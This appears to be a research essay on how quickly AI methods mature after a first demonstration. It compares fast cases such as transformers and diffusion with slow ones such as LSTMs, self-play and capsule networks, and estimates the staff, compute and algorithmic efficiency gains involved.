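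DeepSeek's contribution statement is better evidence for small teams. In it, DeepSeek credits two people, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewarding only correct answers could produce long chains of reasoning and with creating R1-Zero. Others among the 18 core contributors designed the training algorithm, collected problems and kept the computers running.

#### A new paradigm or an addition?

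Some observers regarded o1 as the start of a new paradigm. *o1 a technical primer* argues that it introduced a second way to improve a model's ability with more computing power. Developers had previously improved models mainly by training them for longer on more text, but o1 could also do better by using more computation on each question. The learning signal was also new. A model that learns from correct answers can discover methods that nobody has written down, whereas one that imitates people isn't directly trained to surpass them.

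The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3 and began with the same pre-trained weights. Reasoning models still acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, so they are better described as an addition to transformer language models than as a new paradigm.

The reasoning stage also cost little compared with training the base model. DeepSeek reported that turning its base model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour. It had earlier reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million, so the reasoning stage added roughly 5 percent. The $294,000 figure therefore excludes about 95 percent of the total training cost.

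The base model, DeepSeek-V3, also supplied much of the ability. Guo and colleagues wrote that its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's work. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times as much as GPT-3. With the same method, a model from 2020 would probably have had far fewer correct answers to learn from.

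The hardware was ready too. R1-Zero trained for about eight days on 512 GPUs, a quarter as many as DeepSeek had used for the base model. OpenAI could scale up its reinforcement learning tenfold within months because it had started small compared with the computing power it already owned. Forecasters call this a compute overhang, meaning that enough computing power already exists for a new method to use immediately.

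For these reasons, the 26 months from o1-preview to the Riemann proof measure how fast developers can improve a capability once they have strong base models, large computing clusters and reliable ways to check answers. Counting from the transformer would give nine years and five months. The proof is also a favourable endpoint. This kind of training worked best in mathematics and code from the start, so the paradigm would be expected to look most mature there. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics won't carry over to tasks such as planning a wedding, where no program can check the answer.

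## Which breakthroughs took decades or stalled, and how do they change the answer?

Convolutional networks, LSTM networks, self-play and driverless cars all had a striking early success and then took about twenty years or more to mature. Capsule networks drew wide attention in 2017 but never replaced competing methods. The average maturation time depends heavily on which cases are included, since adding three slow cases to four of the fast ones raises it from about two and a half years to about six.

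| Method | First working demonstration | Endpoint | Time | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | Labelled images, fast chips, better training methods |
| LSTM networks | Long-gap memory tests, 1997 | Google Translate, 2016 | 19 years | Data, fast chips, a way to apply them to translation |
| Self-play | TD-Gammon, 1992 | AlphaZero, 2017 | 25 years | Learning from search, deeper networks, fast chips |
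| Driverless cars | Desert race, 2005 | None by December 2026 | 21 years so far | Reliability in unusual situations |
| Capsule networks | CapsNet, 2017 | None by December 2026 | 9 years so far | A design that improves with size |

### Convolutional networks

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a convolutional network trained to read digits from US postal codes, with an error rate of 1 percent after rejecting about 9 percent of the digits as too uncertain. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that convolutional networks read handwritten digits better than the other methods compared. By then a commercial system based on them was reading several million bank cheques a day, but most researchers who worked on photographs used other methods until AlexNet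 won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

Slow hardware was one reason for the delay. A digit-recognition network from 1989 took three days to train on a workstation, and a 2022 laptop can repeat the training in about 90 seconds. But the researchers also lacked techniques that their hardware could have run. With dropout, rectified linear units and a few other later techniques, the same network makes about 60 percent fewer errors on similar digits. Using these techniques in 1989 would have lengthened the training from three days to about twelve.

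Data mattered too. Training the original network on seven times as many digits removes about a third of its errors. Photographs of everyday objects vary far more than digits, so recognizing them required much larger networks and a collection like ImageNet, which did not exist until 2009.

### LSTM networks

Early recurrent networks had trouble learning from events far back in a sequence. If the training signal shrinks by 10 percent at every step, about 0.003 percent is left after 100 steps. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, whose memory cells carry a value forward without shrinking it. Small units called gates control what enters and leaves each cell. The network solved artificial problems with gaps of more than 1,000 steps, which earlier recurrent networks could not do.

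Google began moving its translation service to LSTM networks in September 2016, almost 19 years after they were introduced in 1997. Its system trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs and took about six days on 96 GPUs, so neither the data nor the computing power would have been available in 1997. Researchers also had to work out how to translate with such networks. In 2014 they used one network to read the sentence and another to write the translation, and they soon added attention.

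The 19-year figure depends on the endpoint chosen, because LSTM networks had already won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009. Their lead in translation was also short, since Google published the transformer, which replaced them, nine months after the switch.

### TD-Gammon

In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM published the first results of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position. If the estimate was 60 percent before a move and 70 percent after it, training pushed the earlier estimate towards 70. At the end of the game, training pushed the last estimate towards the actual result.

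According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon that had trained on 1.5 million games lost to top human players by one point over 40 games. That version used hand-designed features of the board. A version without them played respectably, but not at a professional level.

The survey found that nobody had come close to repeating this success in another game, despite attempts at Go and chess. Researchers kept trying. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists a neural Go program from 1996 and a checkers network from 1999 that achieved good results, but neither led to anything like AlphaGo.

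Pollack and Blair argued in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that the program owed much of its success to backgammon itself. The dice force a program into a wide variety of positions, draws are impossible, and a lucky roll can change the likely winner until late in the game. In a game without dice, a program playing itself can settle into repeating the same mediocre games. To test their explanation, they replaced Tesauro's learning algorithm with a simpler method. They made small random changes to a network's weights and, whenever the changed network won most of its games against the original, moved the original slightly towards it. After 100,000 rounds, their network won 40 percent of its games against a strong public program, and their best networks won about 45 percent. They judged these roughly as good as Tesauro's 1992 version of TD-Gammon, although Tesauro disputed the comparison.

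Backgammon also required less search than chess or Go. The developers of *KnightCap*, a chess program of the late 1990s, pointed out that TD-Gammon could compete with the best humans while looking only one move ahead. It was much harder to build a small network that could choose chess or Go moves that well with so little search.

The failures also discouraged further work. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers had come to see TD-Gammon as a special case. Others had shown that combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could make training unstable, so most of the field turned to simpler models. Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind made training steadier by storing their program's past experiences and training it on random samples of them. Using the same design and settings for every game, the program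 beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games. TD-Gammon had lacked deep networks that learned from the results of a search, and DeepMind's Go programs then added them.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an application, not a single learning method, so they fit the definition of a paradigm poorly. But they show how long a system can take to become reliable after it passes a famous test.

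The test was a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In March 2004, no vehicle completed more than 5 percent of the 142-mile course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course. "The impossible has been achieved," said Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford University (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*). The team's modified Volkswagen, Stanley, covered 132 miles in just under seven hours.

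The race left out much of ordinary driving. According to *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), each team received the route as a list of 2,935 points, with the track width and speed limit at each, so the vehicles did not need to plan a route. When a faster vehicle caught up with a slower one, officials stopped the slower one so that the other could pass it while it was stationary. The vehicles also did not have to handle pedestrians, junctions or traffic lights.

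Thrun later led the Google project that became Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It provided 1.53 million rides in California in September, though the cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

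On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Before the pause, it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 service areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

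Waymo's cars may already be safer than human drivers on average. By the company's own analysis, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. He also noted that remote staff still help when a car runs into trouble. The cars handle common situations well but still struggle with unusual ones, such as a closed lane or a police roadblock.

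### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, who had co-developed AlexNet, published the first working capsule network with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017. A capsule outputs a vector, or list of numbers, whereas each unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number. The vector's magnitude represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt.

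Each capsule predicts the vectors of the capsules in the next layer. In a picture of a face, the capsules for an eye and a mouth might both predict where the face is and how it is tilted. The network strengthens a connection if the prediction points the same way as the next capsule's combined input, and repeats this a few times for every image. Hinton and his colleagues hoped the network would build a tree of parts and wholes that stayed the same when the viewpoint changed.

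The network, CapsNet, matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer parameters than a convolutional network, and it handled distorted digits better. Many researchers then proposed variations. But Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues reported in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that the best capsule network identified only 60 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly on the first guess, compared with about 90 percent for the leading convolutional networks and transformers. A single AlexNet had already reached about 60 percent in 2012.

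To find out why, Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 capsule designs. In one design with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer ever became active. The connections in the middle layers hardly changed from one image to another, so the network was not building a different tree for each image. The team traced the inactive capsules to a training signal that shrank as it passed back through the layers, the same kind of problem that LSTM networks had solved for sequences.

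Capsule networks have not become a leading method after nine years. They still do very well on small tests with unfamiliar viewpoints, as *Vanishing Activations* (2023) points out, and a further idea might make them work on larger images.

### Selection bias

People who cite AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-3 as examples of fast progress choose them because they succeeded, which introduces selection bias. A list of famous successes cannot show how often promising methods succeed, and it probably makes success look faster than it usually is, because people remember quick rises better than slow ones.

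The start dates are biased as well. AlexNet seems the obvious starting point only because convolutional networks became dominant afterwards, and diffusion models drew little attention for five years before the 2020 result that now marks their start. Adding slow cases doesn't remove the bias, because the ones above are famous too, and most methods that failed left little trace outside old conference proceedings.

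### A worked calculation

The geometric mean is a suitable average here because a few very long times affect it less than they affect an ordinary average. To calculate it, multiply the n times together and take the nth root. For image recognition (3.2 years, from October 2012 to December 2015), Go (1.9), language models (2.9) and protein folding (2.0), it is

(3.2 × 1.9 × 2.9 × 2.0)^(1/4) ≈ 2.4 years

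Image generation and reasoning models took 26 months each, so including them would barely change the result. Adding convolutional networks (23 years), LSTM networks (19) and driverless cars (21 so far) gives

(3.2 × 1.9 × 2.9 × 2.0 × 23 × 19 × 21)^(1/7) ≈ 6.1 years

The average is now two and a half times as long, and it is an underestimate because driverless cars are unfinished. Convolutional networks also appear twice, once before AlexNet and once after. Merging the two entries into one 26-year case raises the average to about seven years.

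Seven cases are too few to give a precise answer. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the geometric mean would run from about 2 to 18 years, and the corresponding range for a single new case from about three months to 130 years. Even these ranges assume that the times cluster around a typical value, but none of the seven lies between 3.2 and 19 years. No case took about six years, and that average mostly reflects how many slow cases are on the list. It would be 3.7 years if only driverless cars were added to the four fast cases.

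Capsule networks have not matured, so the geometric mean cannot include them. The median can, because it depends only on the middle of the list. The median for the seven cases above is 3.2 years. Adding capsule networks as an eighth case would raise it to between about 6 and 11 years, depending on when, if ever, they mature.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would list methods when they are first demonstrated and then follow all of them. It could use past years, provided that whoever draws up the list ignores what happened later:

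1. Write down a rule for inclusion, such as any method that beat its established rivals on a public test in a given year.
2. List every method that meets the rule, using only documents from that year.
3. Choose one endpoint for all of them, such as the first year in which most leading systems in the field use the method.
4. Follow every method for the same number of years, and record those that have not reached the endpoint as unfinished.

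Suppose the list has 20 methods: two mature within three years, three take longer, and 15 never mature. Someone who remembers only the five successes would conclude that 40 percent of promising methods mature within three years, when the share across the full list is 10 percent.

The list of breakthroughs has to be made before their outcomes are known, and 2017 shows why. The papers on the transformer and CapsNet appeared at the same conference that December. Both came from small teams at Google and reported better results than established methods. CapsNet also had one of the field's best-known researchers behind it. A fair list made at the time would have included both.

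Such a test would measure both how likely a promising method is to mature and how long it takes if it does. Byrnes's two-year estimate concerns only how long it takes, so capsule networks are weaker evidence against it than LSTM networks are. A digit reader would also be too narrow to mark the start of the two years, but the right starting point is hard to recognise at the time, as Thrun's remark in 2005 shows.

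### Were the slow cases waiting for hardware?

Someone who expects fast progress could argue that the slow methods were waiting for chips that now exist, and that the fast cases are a better guide because a new method could use today's data centres immediately. This is a good reason not to count the full time that convolutional and LSTM networks took to mature. Nobody in 1989 or 1997 could have bought the computing power that these methods eventually used.

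However, slow hardware does not fully explain these delays. The 1989 digit network could have made far fewer errors on the same hardware with later training techniques. Self-play needed a way to learn from search, which faster chips alone would not have provided. Capsule networks had modern GPUs from the start, but researchers found no gain in accuracy from making them deeper. Driverless cars have had fast chips and deep networks for more than a decade, but they still make mistakes in construction zones.

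## How many people and how much computing power did it take?

In the five fast cases with usable records, it took somewhere between 5 and 190 person-years to bring a method from first success to maturity. Training compute rose at least twentyfold in each case, and about 45,000-fold in language models. Most of the compute figures below come from Epoch AI's database of models. The staff figures are much rougher because they are estimated from the author lists of papers.

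| Case | Time | Authors, first and last system | Person-years, low and high | Training compute in FLOP, first and last system | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (AlexNet to ResNet) | 38 months | 3, 4 | 9, 190 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷, 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| Go (AlphaGo to AlphaZero) | 22 months | 20, 13 | 18, 72 | 3.8 × 10²⁰, 5 × 10²² | 140 |
| Language models (transformer to GPT-3) | 35 months | 8, 31 | 24, 94 | 7 × 10¹⁸, 3.1 × 10²³ | 45,000 |
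| Protein folding (AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2) | 24 months | 19, 34 | 34, 136 | 1.0 × 10²⁰, 3.0 × 10²¹ | 30 |
| Image generation (denoising diffusion to Stable Diffusion) | 26 months | 3, 5 | 5, 22 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹, 5.0 × 10²² | 640 |

The table omits reasoning models because OpenAI has not published o1-preview's training compute. The image-generation row starts from the Berkeley team's model of large bedroom photographs. Starting from their model of small images, which took much less compute to train, gives the 9,000-fold growth mentioned earlier.

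### Estimating the staff

A first estimate multiplies three numbers:

person-years = authors × project length in years × share of working time

Papers rarely state how much of their time researchers spent on the work, and researchers usually have several projects at once, so the low figures are based on half of each person's time. These figures include only people listed on papers published after the first working demonstration.

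For Go, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers have 19 different authors between them, and 22 months is about 1.9 years. The low figure assumes each author spent half their time on the work, which gives 19 × 1.9 × 0.5, or about 18 person-years. If all 19 worked on nothing else, the figure is about 36.

Even 36 is probably too low. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master have no papers of their own, so the count leaves out anyone who worked only on those versions. It also leaves out the engineers who ran Google's data centres, and may leave out people whose experiments failed. The high figure doubles the total again, to 72, to allow for them. That last doubling is a guess, because we can't tell from an author list how many people it omits. The rows for language models, protein folding and image generation use the same method.

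In image recognition, rival teams matter more than uncredited colleagues. The answer depends on how many of them to include:

| People counted | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| The ResNet team | 4 people × 1 year × 0.5 | 2 |
| The teams behind all six systems from Clarifai to ResNet | 18 people × 1 year × 0.5 | 9 |
| Every team in the contests of 2013 to 2015 | 96 entries × 4 people × 1 year × 0.5 | 192 |

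The last row assumes that each team had four people and that 2015 had 36 teams, the same number as 2014. It leaves out everyone who worked on image recognition but didn't enter the contest.

Two person-years is a fair estimate of the work that went into ResNet itself, but a company repeating all three years of progress in secret would also go through many of the failed attempts. It might still need fewer than 192 person-years, since rival teams often duplicated one another's work. The range for image generation would also be higher if it included the diffusion researchers at OpenAI and Google.

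Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years is within the ranges for image recognition, Go and language models, slightly below the range for protein folding, and above the range for image generation. It is therefore in line with past cases as an estimate of the labour needed to mature a method, but the teams in those cases had a great deal of help.

### What the teams did not make themselves

The person-years above leave out four kinds of input that other people supplied.

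- **Data.** AlphaFold 2 learned from about 100,000 protein structures. If each had taken one experimenter just three months, the collection would represent 25,000 person-years, almost two hundred times the high estimate for AlphaFold 2 itself. Image recognition depended on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the first AlphaGo on games by amateurs, and GPT-3 on text that millions of people had put on the web.
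- **Chips.** Nvidia designed the GPUs, Google designed the TPUs that DeepMind used, and Microsoft built the cluster for GPT-3.
- **Software libraries.** AlexNet's developers had to write their own GPU code. Later teams could use free libraries such as Caffe and Google's TensorFlow, which work out automatically how to adjust each weight.
- **Published methods.** DeepMind used ResNet's shortcuts in Go, and OpenAI used Google's transformer.

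Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, measured how much language-model developers use others' innovations by recording which known innovations went into each of the ten largest publicly documented models. Innovations from Google, not counting DeepMind, appeared most often, about three times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI was first to publish a model like GPT-3, but other organisations had developed much of what went into such models.

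A new small team could get most of these inputs free or rent them. That makes low staff figures more plausible for future projects, as long as the new paradigm can use the same data, chips and software. A method that needed a new kind of chip, or data that nobody had collected, would take far more labour.

### Do small teams make the breakthroughs?

The best-known evidence that small teams have an advantage comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The study counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the sources it built on, as if it had replaced them. If later authors usually cited both, the study counted the work as developing existing ideas.

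The disruption index puts this into numbers:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. D ranges from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 preprint, found that disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Lone authors and five-person teams were equally likely to write a highly cited paper, but the lone authors' papers were 72 percent more likely to be highly disruptive. Different kinds of people might choose different team sizes, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by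 the same scientist.

In October 2026 the Princeton sociologists Huang and Xie disputed the result in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They pointed out that larger teams cite more references, and that a longer reference list lowers D whatever the paper contains. Suppose F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, so that D is 0.1. With a longer reference list, two of the six papers in F might have cited one of the added references and moved to B, and another 20 papers might have joined R. D would then be (4 − 6) / 40, or −0.05, and the same work would count as development.

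Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until they had as few as papers by lone authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also devised an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. By that measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Lingfei Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They argued that the new index gives too much weight to minor references. An obscure reference has few citations, so only a small share of the papers that cite a famous work can also cite that reference. The new index therefore scores the famous work as if it had replaced the reference, even if it built on that reference. In their example, a Nobel-winning experiment that extended another group's discovery of an exotic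 state of matter scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that those by several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5 percent with the lowest D. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. But large teams could also produce more of the papers with the highest D, so the result does not show that small teams disrupt more, and that claim is now the weaker of the two.

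Neither side's results are easy to apply to AI. In the 2017 preprint, computer science and engineering were consistent exceptions to the pattern, probably because the data covered only journals and researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences. AlexNet, ResNet, the transformer, GPT-3 and denoising diffusion all appeared at conferences.

The AI cases only partly fit the idea that large teams do the developing. Author lists grew from 8 to 31 in language models and from 19 to 34 in protein folding, which fits. But ResNet had four authors and Stable Diffusion had five, so small teams also produced mature systems. In Go, the first demonstration had more authors than the mature system.

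### Computing power at the start and at the end

First demonstrations have needed little computing power by today's standards, while some mature systems have needed a great deal. One way to compare them is by how long each would take to train on eight H100s, data-centre GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so if training reaches 40 percent of that speed, eight of them do about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

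| Case | First demonstration on eight H100s | Mature system on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Go | 33 hours | 6 months |
| Language models | 36 minutes | 3 years |
| Protein folding | 9 hours | 11 days |
| Image generation | 7 hours | 6 months |

These times don't account for memory limits, which would prevent eight chips from training GPT-3 in the ordinary way. They also cover only one training run, so a project with many experiments would take much longer. Still, a small company today could afford to reproduce any of the first demonstrations, as well as the mature systems in image recognition and protein folding.

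Other influential methods started with just as little computing power. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the 2014 work that introduced attention for translation used about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It puts generative adversarial networks, the image generators that diffusion later overtook, at less than 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting weights, at less than 6 × 10¹⁶, about an eighth of AlexNet's total.

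Later researchers have also reached old milestones in Go on modest hardware. David Wu, who wrote *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) alone, estimated that his program KataGo reached the level of a strong professional, or slightly above, in a week on several dozen GPUs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a program that came close to AlphaGo's level after five months on seven GPUs (about 1,060 GPU-days), without human games or any search during training. AlphaGo used 50 GPUs for four weeks (1,400 GPU-days), though the newer GPUs were probably much faster. A team with few chips can sometimes compensate by training for longer.

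#### Why figures for Go disagree

Published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of more than 200. Epoch AI's database lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but Epoch AI had earlier named AlphaGo Zero as one of the first two models above 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI estimated that it used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The low figure probably leaves out the computation for the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. In its 40-day run, the network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Evaluating a position took about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and learning from it took three times as much. Multiplying these numbers gives 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the database.

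The total should include the compute used to play the training games, because the program could not have learned without them. AlphaZero played about 21 million games of Go in training. At 200 moves per game, 800 simulations per move and 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per simulation, that comes to 5 × 10²² FLOP, the figure in the table. The database's figure for AlphaZero is 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would mean it needed less compute than the original AlphaGo.

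#### How much of the growth came from the method?

Training compute was rising across the whole field, so some growth would have happened anyway. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. At that rate, compute would have risen about 39-fold in the 38 months from AlexNet to ResNet, nearly twice the actual increase. Image recognition therefore matured even though its training compute grew more slowly than that of the largest models.

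Training compute for language models grew far faster than the overall trend. The compute used in record-setting training runs doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, or every 7.5 months excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. At either rate, compute would have risen less than 30-fold in the 35 months from the transformer to GPT-3, but it rose 45,000-fold.

Most of the difference comes from how small the first transformer was. In 2016, DeepMind had already used about 270 times as much compute for AlphaGo Lee as the first transformer needed, and AlphaGo Zero's longest run in 2017 used about as much as GPT-3 did in 2020. The hardware for a model of GPT-3's size already existed when the transformer appeared, at least inside Google. Developers took three years to decide that language models were worth that much compute and to learn how to use it.

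### How much computing do new ideas need?

Maturing a method takes experiments as well as a final training run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how much computing such experiments use. Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading language models with downloadable weights. They include changes to the network, better ways of preparing text, and methods for spreading the work across many chips.

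For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced or validated it to estimate the total FLOP for all the models its developers had trained, including those that served only as comparisons, and the speed of their hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly six times as much as its largest model alone. They ran on eight GPUs with a combined speed of 85 trillion operations per second.

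He estimated both the total arithmetic and the speed of the hardware because some innovations use little arithmetic but many chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP. Most of these nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so developers can check them with a few test passes instead of training a whole model. But developers need a large cluster to show that a method for splitting a model across a thousand GPUs works. Developers tested one such method on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

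Excluding nine innovations, the FLOP used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1 times a year, but computing per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and one that takes significant arithmetic will need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

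#### What a limit on computing would have allowed

Some proposals for controlling AI would limit the computing power a developer may use. Barnett examined how many of the innovations two strict limits would have ruled out. One capped total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, and the other capped hardware at eight H100s. He found that each would have ruled out only about half, and concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

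Barnett's list supports the result for FLOP, since about 20 of the 36 innovations fall below GPT-2's total. The result for hardware is less certain, because he could find the hardware speed for only 23 innovations, 13 of which fall clearly below eight H100s. Ten of the other 13 used more than 10²² FLOP, so their developers probably had larger clusters. Fewer than half of the 36 may therefore have been originally developed on less than eight H100s. Only about a dozen clearly fall below both limits.

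More of the work Barnett studied might have been possible with fewer chips. Researchers could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier or let the hardware run for longer. The work dates from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of computing power and little need to conserve it.

Other omissions make innovation look as if it took fewer resources than it did. The estimates exclude unpublished failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and later work to confirm that the idea still helped in larger models. They also exclude secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

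Testing an improvement takes much less computing than training the system that uses it. At 40 percent of top speed, eight H100s would need about 34 years to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 380 years to train the largest Llama 3 model. A company with eight H100s could have developed many of the ideas in these models but could not have built the models themselves. To build a mature system, it would need a much larger cluster or, as Byrnes expects, a paradigm that requires far less training compute.

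## After the first success, do improvements keep coming or soon run out?

Researchers disagree about how much a method can still improve once it works. Some think that within a few years people get close to the best a method can do with the available data and chips, and that later refinements add little. Others think a working method is still full of inefficiencies, and that thousands of person-years of small improvements eventually make it hundreds or thousands of times more efficient.

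Language models are the best-studied case. Most of the measured gains in their training efficiency seem to come from two changes, the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Better data and reasoning training have also brought large gains, but these are harder to measure.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes loosely associates the first view with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the best machine-learning results of 2017 in three years, or only 60 person-years, if they had that year's hardware, data and general software. Byrnes mostly agrees, except about new paradigms, which may be hard to discover.

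A fast takeoff is more likely if Christiano is right, because a small company could turn a curiosity into a very powerful system before rivals or governments reacted. If the same progress takes thousands of person-years, many teams would have to work for years and would produce a series of weaker systems along the way, unless AI systems did most of the research themselves.

### The eight-month estimate

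Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given result had fallen. They compared the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Their formula starts from a scaling law, in which loss L falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D rise, and makes both terms shrink over time:

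L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set the pace of progress. A, B, α and β are constants. Under this formula, a newer model that gets the same loss as an older one with fewer parameters or less text is evidence of better algorithms.

In the best fit, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 gives a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold. Because the gains compound, the interval implies a very wide range of totals. Over ten years, halving every 14.3 months gives a 340-fold gain, and halving every 4.5 months gives a gain of more than 100 million-fold.

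The formula also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which algorithms changed how quickly loss fell with scale, and these predicted the data almost as well. So the published results could not rule out a very different explanation, that a few changes became more valuable as models grew.

### Taking modern features out again

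Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that explanation on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one feature at a time with an older version and measured how many times as much compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the modern feature halves the compute needed.

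| Modern feature | Purpose | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Adjusts each weight by its own step size | Plain gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rescaling before each layer | Keeps values in a steady range | Rescaling after each layer | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding | Marks each token's position | The 2017 transformer's position signal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Sets how units respond to their input | GeLU | 1.17 |
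| Cosine schedule | Lowers the learning rate during training | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then reversed four of these changes together, keeping AdamW, to approximate the 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would need 3.43 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. An old part may fit badly in a modern network, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) had reported a larger combined gain, 3.5 times, from a different set of three features in a model with 165 million parameters.

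The move from LSTM networks to transformers made a much bigger difference. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This kind of improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. The gap between the modern transformer and the recreated 2017 version hardly changed with scale.

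The second scale-dependent change was the 2022 correction to the ratio of training text to parameters, which showed that GPT-3 had been too large for its compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published scaling laws that the correction makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the scale of leading models in 2025.

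By extrapolation to that scale, the changes together made training 21,400 times as efficient as with an LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 846, and the corrected ratio contributed a factor of nearly 10. These two changes accounted for 91 percent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

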